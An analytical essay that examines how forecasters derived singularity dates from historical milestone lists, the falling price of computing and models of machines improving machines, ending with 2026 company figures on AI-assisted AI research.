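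Modis's first list of twenty milestones came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice might be biased. He therefore collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). They included timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Modis sorted the dates into bins that covered longer periods further back in time, and adjusted the bins until each held one cluster. The peaks of these clusters became his 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

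Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis distrusted its dates because Sagan seemed to have filled the calendar one slot at a time. Modis therefore added a thirteenth list of his own, partly to cover that century.

The older milestones group loosely related events. One combines the invention of zero and decimals with the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. Their dates have also changed. In Modis's original series, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, placing fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

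Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. It follows that

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. This "complexity" is simply the gap turned upside down, so the only things he had measured were dates.

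He then fitted two curves to these values, using the milestone's number in place of the calendar year. One was an exponential, on which each gap is a little under half the one before, and it put the next gaps at 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years. In a later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis converted these into milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and noted that none had appeared. The remaining gaps add up to less than three years, so on this curve they would have shrunk to zero in about 2020. An exponential in milestone numbers therefore goes to infinity at a finite date in calendar time, which is probably why people who call this pattern "exponential" and people who call it "hyperbolic" so often misunderstand each other.

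### Korotayev's pole in 2029

Korotayev converted each gap into a rate, the number of turning points per year, by dividing one by the gap. He then looked for the pole that gave the best fit between this rate and the number of years left. For the Kurzweil–Modis series, which drops the Big Bang and has 27 milestones, he found

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

after rounding an exponent of 1.003 to 1. In other words, each gap is about half the time left until 2029. Turning points came roughly once in a thousand years around the time of Christ and once in a hundred around 1800. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. An ordinary exponential in calendar time accounts for only 28%, according to a chart in Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a new edition of the same study.

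He did the same for a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which has 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The pole fell in 2027, and the fit was just as close. Panov had already calculated a pole in 2004 by assuming that each phase is shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he found to be 2.67.

Korotayev treats the 2029 pole as a sign that the trend has to change, not as a date when he expects technology to explode. He thinks a long slowdown began around the early 1970s, when population stopped growing hyperbolically. His evidence for the slowdown comes from population, economic growth and counts of innovations. The two lists can't show it because both end in the 1990s.

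### How few events fix the date

A fit of 99.9% is less decisive than it sounds because the gaps between turning points range from 45 years to six billion. A curve that typically missed by a factor of two would still account for about 98% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Korotayev's curve is much more accurate than that, typically missing by around 20%.

Even so, the ancient milestones reveal almost nothing about the date of the pole. Moving the pole by a century changes the expected gap after the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Only the last few gaps are short enough to matter. Each can be put into Korotayev's formula alone to see which pole it implies:

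| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Implied pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 2053 |

Korotayev had only the first four rows. The last row uses Modis's later decision to count AI as a milestone, dated to 2023. So 2029 is a compromise between dates a century apart, and the twentieth-century dates depend heavily on one man's view of what mattered.

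That view is hard to trust because people remember recent events in more detail. Adams, for example, suggested that the generation after 1900 might regard the shift to electromagnetic thinking as the sharpest change of direction the human mind had ever made. A century later, Modis grouped electricity with the telephone, the car and the aeroplane in a single milestone. Later compilers may well group the transistor with the internet in the same way, which would lengthen the last gaps between milestones. Modis argues that a short list of only the greatest events keeps their importance roughly equal. This works tolerably for the distant past, but judging which recent events are among the greatest takes hindsight that compilers don't yet have.

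Kelly raises a different objection, that any log-log chart of this type will show a singularity at time zero, which is always now. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years short of the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the line continued straight to Drum's own day.

Kelly is right about charts that measure time backwards from the present. Each event on a list must fall between the previous one and today, so no gap can be longer than the time since it began. Picking events at fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale produces gaps proportional to their age, and a straight line pointing at the present. Modis's bins lengthen with age and hold one milestone each, so they make this pattern likely even before anyone draws a curve.

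Korotayev avoids the literal form of the objection because he chose the pole that gave the best fit, which fell 34 years after the last milestone. Still, these dates tend to fall close to the time they are calculated. Adams's main date was 12 years ahead, the pole implied by Modis's exponential was 18 years ahead, and Korotayev's two dates were 9 and 11 years ahead. Panov published his date in 2005, a year after it had passed.

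### An S-curve that also peaks now

Modis preferred his other curve, the logistic or S-curve, on which growth speeds up until a midpoint and then slows down. It fitted the 2002 data somewhat better than the exponential, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but these results rule out neither curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also says that Modis's series could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

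The fitted S-curve reached its midpoint in about 1990, when it was 50.1% complete, according to Modis (2024) in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. In 2002 he inferred that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but the timing of the transistor and the internet is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Modis's S-curve predicted the next milestone for around 2033, 38 years after the internet. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as that milestone and dated it to 2023, a gap of 28 years. His exponential curve had predicted a gap of 13 years, and Korotayev's formula gives 17. The S-curve came closest, but it was ten years off, and Modis was assessing his own forecast.

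Modis's newer analysis starts with the domestication of fire and has 14 milestones. One of its main sources is a list of 25 events that ChatGPT produced and Modis checked and edited. He now places the peak between the internet and AI, and expects the next milestone around 2050. In 2002 he also placed the peak just before the newest milestone, so it has moved forward with the present, much as Kelly would expect. Modis supports the idea of a peak by comparing society to cream stirred into coffee, which is simple to describe before and after mixing but complicated in between. The comparison gives some reason to expect that complexity will eventually fall, but it doesn't show why the fall would begin now.

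### How independent the lists are

Korotayev's main answer to the sceptics is that two separate lists, one by Modis and one by Panov, gave nearly the same curve. He had begun as a sceptic, with many complaints about how the two men chose and dated their events, but the similarity between the curves changed his mind. Neither man knew of the other's work, and they had no sources in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. Only one milestone has roughly the same name and date in both lists, and Modis has ten events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, while Panov has seven.

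The lists were compiled independently, so the pattern doesn't come from one person's arbitrary choices, but it is less clear that their agreement reveals a law of history. Scientists in Moscow and Geneva learn the same geological eras, stages of the Stone Age, and division into ancient, medieval and modern times. These periods already get shorter towards the present, partly because more evidence survives from recent times. If two lists contain different events but produce the same curve, a shared habit of dividing the recent past more finely would explain the match about as well as a law of history would.

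The method is also too imprecise to justify a difference as small as two years between the poles, since Panov and Korotayev used the same list and got dates 23 years apart. Korotayev himself warns in a footnote against taking too seriously how closely the dates match each other and von Foerster's.

He has a better argument, based on calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between Panov's successive revolutions in human history. The time between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. On Kremer's account of invention, turning points should arrive at a rate proportional to population, so their hyperbolic pattern would follow from hyperbolic population growth. This is a plausible explanation for the human part of the list. It also means that the list adds little independent evidence for a date, since the population growth behind it stopped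 accelerating in the 1960s.

The work of inventors can't explain the Cambrian explosion or the first mammals. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, reports that the universe's development slowed for the first few billion years, so the acceleration does not go back to the beginning. Modis had assumed that it did when he proposed, in 2002, a single law in force since the Big Bang.

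## Dates taken from the falling price of computing

The two best-known singularity dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are based on the falling price of computing. The method is to estimate how many calculations a human brain performs per second, then extend the trend in how much calculation a given sum buys to find the year when hardware that fast becomes affordable. The brain estimate is needed because an exponential curve has no threshold of its own to mark a particular year.

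### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started making such estimates in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls trying to measure the shortfall by comparing the switching of neurons with that of circuits. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of AI researchers' computers. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold each decade, so he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could close the gap in ten years. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

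Nobody funded such a project. Moravec then looked for a better yardstick, and found it in the retina, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

- The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement at a time, and repeats them ten times a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina is worth 10^9 instructions per second.
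- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes it worth 10^14.

He set the price at $1,000, reasoning that a machine doing a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that $1,000 would buy enough computing for a humanlike robot in the 2020s.

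In 1998, an individual AI program could use about 500 million instructions per second. Moravec's target of 100 trillion was 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings away. Doubling every 12 months would reach it in 2015, every 18 months in 2024, and every two years in 2033. Moravec thought doubling might speed up, but his published date was more cautious than that would imply.

Summaries of Moravec's work often say that he predicted human-level machines by 2010 in *Mind Children* (1988) and by 2040 in *Robot*, which he was finishing in 1998. Moravec himself described the 1988 forecast as 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The 2010 date seems to refer to a supercomputer costing around $10 million. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold per decade, the same power would be available at a thousandth of the price 15 years later, in about 2025, so the two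 versions are compatible. The 2040 date is for abilities, which Moravec expected to arrive after the hardware. In the 1998 paper he compared progress to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, "within another half century".

His target became a hundred times harder between the two books. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and the price he allowed fell from $10,000 to $1,000. The date stayed close to 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

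Moravec also offered an explanation for why AI had disappointed people for so long. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but research groups bought ever cheaper machines, and a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. Progress picked up when that figure rose. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected by asking whether, if computing power drives progress, one should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. The companies that now lead the field have done something like the first of these.

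### Vinge's thirty years

In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of the talk that gave his 2005–2030 forecast, Vernor Vinge (1993) based that forecast on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. He had no estimate of his own for how far computers were from matching the human brain, so he relied on a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992. A minority there thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could leave computers ten billion times too slow.

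Counted from the date of the workshop, the majority view gives a range of 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's window. But that range was for when hardware would match the brain, and Vinge expected the software to take many false starts and to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. If the hardware had matched the brain only near the end of the range, his window would have left no time for the software. He may have been counting on the other routes he described, such as people and computers working together so closely that the pair counts as superhuman.

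He also wrote that there might be no singularity if the pessimists about neurons were right. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further progress required.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil claims that the trend behind these forecasts is a law. He argues that evolution, including that of technology, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so progress grows exponentially. Progress with any one method follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new method then takes over. His evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, which used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the century and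 about every year by its end.

His mathematical model has three quantities: computing power per dollar (V), knowledge of how to build computers (W), and spending on computing (N).

V = C1 · W

dW/dt = C2 · N · V

Better knowledge makes better computers, and using more and better computers produces knowledge faster. With constant spending, V grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, the growth rate of V does too, and the result is a double exponential, which, like Ord's example, has no pole. (Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip that makes growth slower than this, but the equations do give a double exponential.) The curve he fitted to the machines is

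calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve fits the century's machines fairly well, but it is inconsistent with the model's mechanism. In the model, the growth rate of V rises in proportion to spending, while in the fitted formula it rises by about 1.2% a year. Spending on computers has grown many times faster than that since the 1940s. The formula is therefore better seen as a description of past prices than as a consequence of a law.

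Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that capacity in 2023 and the combined capacity of ten billion brains in 2049. Elsewhere in the same essay, he gives about 2020 as the date for one brain's capacity at $1,000, in line with his earlier predictions, and 2010 for a supercomputer with that capacity.

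From 2000 onwards, his figures also assume that machines would mostly perform the simple calculations used in artificial neural networks, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this assumption brings the dates forward by about six years.

### From 2029 to 2045

The 2029 date allows several years for the software to be developed once the hardware exists. Kurzweil expected much of that software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicted that machines would reach human level in 2029, and he has kept the date since. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the prediction that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do".

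Kurzweil uses a much larger threshold for 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* he reasoned that one machine equal to a person would not transform civilisation, and nor would a stock of machines roughly equal to all living people, which he expected in the early 2030s. He therefore asked when one year's production of computers would exceed all human intelligence by a factor of a billion. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending would buy 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the 10^26 for ten billion brains at a rounded 10^16 each.

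The sixteen years are mainly the time computing needs to go from matching one brain to a billion times the capacity of all humanity. The argument includes no reason for choosing a billion. With a threshold of a thousand times and the same spending, Kurzweil's 2001 formula would have put the singularity about fourteen years earlier. The price trend also became steeper between his publications, since the 2001 formula doesn't reach 10^26 until almost 2049. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil said that information technology was doubling in power every year and would improve by a factor of a billion in 25 years. Yearly doubling gives a factor of only 34 million in that time, so reaching a billion requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

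When Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in 2024, he kept both dates but spoke of human intelligence growing a millionfold by 2045. That is about ten doublings short of his earlier figure of a billion, which ought to change a date read off a curve.

### How much an error matters

If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times too low, the price of computing must fall by a further factor of ten, which takes 3.3 doublings of computing power per dollar. His formula has a doubling time of just under 11 months around 2023, so the date moves three years, from 2023 to 2026. The table shows this and other estimates. The last column starts from the formula's figure for 2001 but assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

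| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | Year on Kurzweil's formula | Year if power per dollar doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2016 | 2029 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 2020 | 2038 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2045 |
| 2 × 10^17 | 2026 | 2051 |

Kurzweil was right that a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power matters little if prices fall as fast as he assumed, because it shifts his date by only three years. The price trend matters far more. If prices fall at the slower postwar rate, his date comes 22 years later, and each tenfold error shifts it by more than six years.

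The uncertainty about the brain's computing power is also much larger than tenfold. Estimates at the 1992 workshop differed by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings, which would take about 35 years at 18 months each. They differed partly because the forecasters counted different things. Kurzweil counted every connection between neurons, while Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of thousands of neurons. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too little to simulate a real one.

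The answer also depends on the task. By Moravec's measure, human arithmetic is equivalent to less than one instruction per second, while Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of a brain. Moravec took the chess result as support for his estimate because he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but there is little reason to choose that fraction except that it makes the two numbers agree.

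### The complexity brake

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Vinge pointed out that a slower computer might run the same mind slowly, so even "necessary" is a little strong. The larger dispute is over how soon the software will come.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves discussed this in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Allen and Greaves argued that human-level software has to come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch, and they thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045.

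Allen and Greaves expected brain science to be too slow because of what they called the complexity brake. In extracts printed in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs come irregularly and don't double on a schedule. Duplicating a brain faces a similar obstacle. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they give the example of a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. They thought AI research was far from building an equivalent of the brain from scratch, and that the complexity brake applied to that work too.

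Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil said he had written it to answer such objections, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. In the book, he argues that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year, and that a whole region of the brain can be simpler to model than one of its neurons, just as a programmer can describe a circuit without the physics of its transistors. He adds that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple because the genome that specifies it is small. Moravec had similarly argued in 1998 that a few billion bits of genome cannot list the connections of 100 billion neurons, so much of the brain must consist of repeated structures that learning then shapes.

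The genome argument limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to discover. Even a simple design can take a very long time to work out from the finished brain. Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast brain science was moving or how far it had to go, so AI Impacts judged that their argument didn't contain enough to settle the question.

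Most of the advances in AI since then have come by the third route. Researchers trained very large artificial neural networks on text and images, using methods whose basic form dates from the 1980s, without a deep theory of cognition or a brain scan. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but their main reason for concluding that human-level AI won't arrive by 2045 is now much weaker. The conclusion itself could still prove correct.

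### What $1,000 bought

In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card with a list price of $999. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 5.6 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, or 1.8 × 10^15 in much less precise 4-bit arithmetic under favourable conditions. Shops often charged more than the list price, and a buyer still needs the rest of a computer, but neither changes the comparison much.

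| Forecast | Brain estimate | Price | Date forecast | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | reached early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | roughly reached |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | 11 to 360 times short |

Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well. Speed doubled 16.8 times in the 27 years between his figure of 500 million instructions per second and the card's ordinary speed, or once every 19 months, which is close to the 1980s pace. The comparison favors his forecast, because a graphics card reaches its speed only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel parts, but neural networks are that kind of work.

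Kurzweil's forecast for cheap hardware was too early. By the cruder count, which is closer to the simple operations he had in mind, the card reached in 2025 the level his formula gave for 2020. By the ordinary count, it was nine years behind. Neither gap can have closed in 2026, because even if computing power per dollar had started doubling every year, the rate he expected around 2000, the smaller gap would last until 2028 and the larger one until 2033. His supercomputer forecast was closer, since the first machine to pass 2 × 10^16 on the standard benchmark did so in 2013, three years late.

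Faster hardware did not by itself give machines the predicted abilities. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, a supercomputer as powerful as a brain already existed in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. It was not available for robotics, and nobody knew how to make it think. The robot vehicles Moravec was working on at the time ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy.

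A $1,000 graphics card can now run a modest language model that converses fluently and writes simple programs, which would have astonished most people in 1998. But such a model does not equal a person, and the strongest AI systems run on far more expensive machines in data centres. Abilities have arrived in much the order Moravec expected, with theorem proving well ahead of housework.

Training is the largest cost that the method leaves out. Moravec foresaw that big computers "at the factory" would do the learning and that cheap machines would then run copies of the result. He suggested that the factory machines might be perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 calculations. A machine with Moravec's brain-equivalent speed would need more than 6,000 years to do that many, and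 one with Kurzweil's would need 32 years. The price of brain-equivalent hardware is therefore a poor guide to when anyone can afford to produce the software. That has depended on how much a few companies were willing to spend, which none of the three forecasters included in his calculation of when human-level machines would arrive.

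## Dates taken from machines that improve machines

Forecasters can use the price of computing to predict, at best, when the first machine will think as well as a person. Some have tried to date what comes next by assuming that such machines would take over the design of their successors and get faster at it each time. For decades nobody could check this assumption against data, because no machine did AI research. In 2026, AI companies published figures on how much of their research AI does.

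### Good's argument and his date

I. J. Good worked out the argument in talks in 1962 and 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has three steps:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
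3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

I. J. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute given the definition, apart from one small gap. Good compared the machine with any one person, but a large team would have built it. A machine could outperform each engineer and still do worse than the whole team, though running many copies of it might make up the difference.

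The third step is much weaker. Even if a machine could design a better one, that wouldn't settle how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If each design took twice as long as the one before, machines would keep improving forever, but too slowly to count as an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to Good's "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion need not follow if good ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

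Good's argument contains no date. He separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He had been bolder in a 1959 report. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed early AI forecasts, quotes his guess that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. Good also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, so his date depended partly on progress in brain science. The date was wrong, but that doesn't count against the three steps of his argument.

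### How a loop gives a date

If machines take 24 months to double their own ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, then all the doublings fit into a finite time, as on the hyperbola. The series of 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on adds up to 48 months.

In general, let the first doubling take a time T and each later one r times as long as the one before. The total is

S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

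Multiplying every term by r gives the same series without its first term, so rS = S − T, and therefore

S = T / (1 − r)

This holds only if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the total has no limit. (Ord's r, earlier, was an exponent; an exponent of 2 in his equation gives a ratio of one half here.) With a first doubling of 24 months, the results are:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all doublings |
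|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 4 years |
| 0.7 | 1 month | 6.7 years |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 20 years |
| 0.99 | 22 months | 200 years |
| 1 | 24 months | no finite date |
| 1.1 | 57 months | no finite date |

When r is close to 1, the date is very sensitive to it. Someone who timed two successive doublings at 24 and 22 months would put the pole 24 years after the start. If the second had actually taken 23 months, the pole would be 48 years after the start.

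The sum also assumes that doublings can become arbitrarily short. With r at one half, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, which is too short to build and test a computer. If no doubling can take less than a month, the series runs 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on, and there is no pole. But ability would then still grow about 4,000-fold every year.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

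Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, wrote equations for the loop of machines improving machines twenty years after Good's paper. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed seven milestones, the first of which had already been reached.

| Milestone | What it is | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that began modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | in 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 |
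| C, D | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself; one that can absorb almost any English text | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's in a few fields | a few years later |
| F | A machine equal to the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | about 11 years after F |

The last interval comes from the equations. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

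dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In the first equation, the same money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the parameter A so that a research community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years.

For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time, which he called the "infinity point". He put it at 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving his equations gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. With R at 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, then in 2.8, then in 1.4, which almost exactly matches the series above with r at one half.

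The calendar date depends on his hardware estimates. In 1985 he guessed that a computer as powerful as a brain would cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce the total to 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would put the infinity point in about 2036, provided somebody had worked out how to make the machines think.

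Like Ord, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, so he predicted only that growth would be at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. Even that estimate depends heavily on the end of the curve, because in his equations the community reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

He was least sure that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had always required radically new technology. His second equation also leaves out the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. In it, a community a hundred times as large cuts prices a hundred times as fast, even after it has made the easy discoveries.

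### Yudkowsky's four years

In November 1996, on a mailing list for people interested in the far future, Robin Hanson argued that intelligence might become harder to increase so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves than duller ones had. Yudkowsky answered that speed alone would be enough. He reasoned that computing power doubles every two years, so if computers did the research, it would double every two years of *their* time, and a computer twice as fast would do two years' work in one. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and computing power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

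Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as being smart, and asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling. Later research gave him some support. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That rise in difficulty makes little difference to Yudkowsky's sum, however. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes about 15% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, r rises from 0.50 to about 0.57, and the total rises from four years to four years and eight months. Steps that do not speed up with the researchers' thinking, such as building factories, are a much bigger problem for the scenario.

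In 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant "Recursive Moore's Law" to illustrate positive feedback, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation" because nothing justified assuming the same doubling time forever. He remained confident about the conclusion. He thought that with a computer equal to the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an intelligence beyond human scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". The longer time is almost 9,000 times the shorter, which suggests how little anyone knew about r.

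### What would keep the doublings getting shorter

For r to stay below 1, each improvement has to speed up research by more than rising difficulty slows it down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes this condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, while below 1 its effects die away.

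Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop has taken hold. More money and more chips speed up development, but in Burtsev's basic model they do not change R_AI. R_AI can also rise above 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration. He also finds that companies can pass the threshold jointly when none has passed it alone, if they learn enough from each other's advances.

People who expect an explosion rely mainly on the fact that software can be copied. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and twenty others, notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought to his article that machines would also have an advantage in sharing information. Scientists can convey only a limited amount through speech,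 while the parts of one large machine could share all their information, so a machine ten times as large might do far more than ten times the work.

On the other side, a second post in Princeton CITP's series on the singularity uses computer chess to argue that large inputs can produce modest results. Chess programs' ratings rose linearly for over thirty years, although computing power and the programs' efficiency both grew exponentially. The argument is weaker than it looks because whether progress seems slow depends on the scale used. Every extra 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds.

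Bottlenecks seem to deserve more weight. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million artificial researchers would have to share the same machines. The gains from improving one component can also run out. If a training run spends half its time on each of two processes, and AI makes one of them instantaneous, the run still takes half as long as before. Some methods also pay off mainly in larger training runs, so developers would need more chips to get most of the benefit.

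Several doublings in a row could still each take less time than the last. Burtsev and Cunningham's group both describe temporary spurts, in which the loop speeds up until the remaining problems become too hard or an input runs short. In the formula, r would start below 1 and later rise above it. Anyone who calculated a date from the early doublings would predict a pole that doesn't exist.

Burtsev's model also limits how fast AI can improve itself. An improvement helps research only once it is part of a working successor, so a gain can be multiplied by at most R_AI in each development cycle, however much research is done in that time.

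### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that evidence from inside AI companies is needed. Most of the available figures therefore come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in September. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction, and it did none of the work without people.

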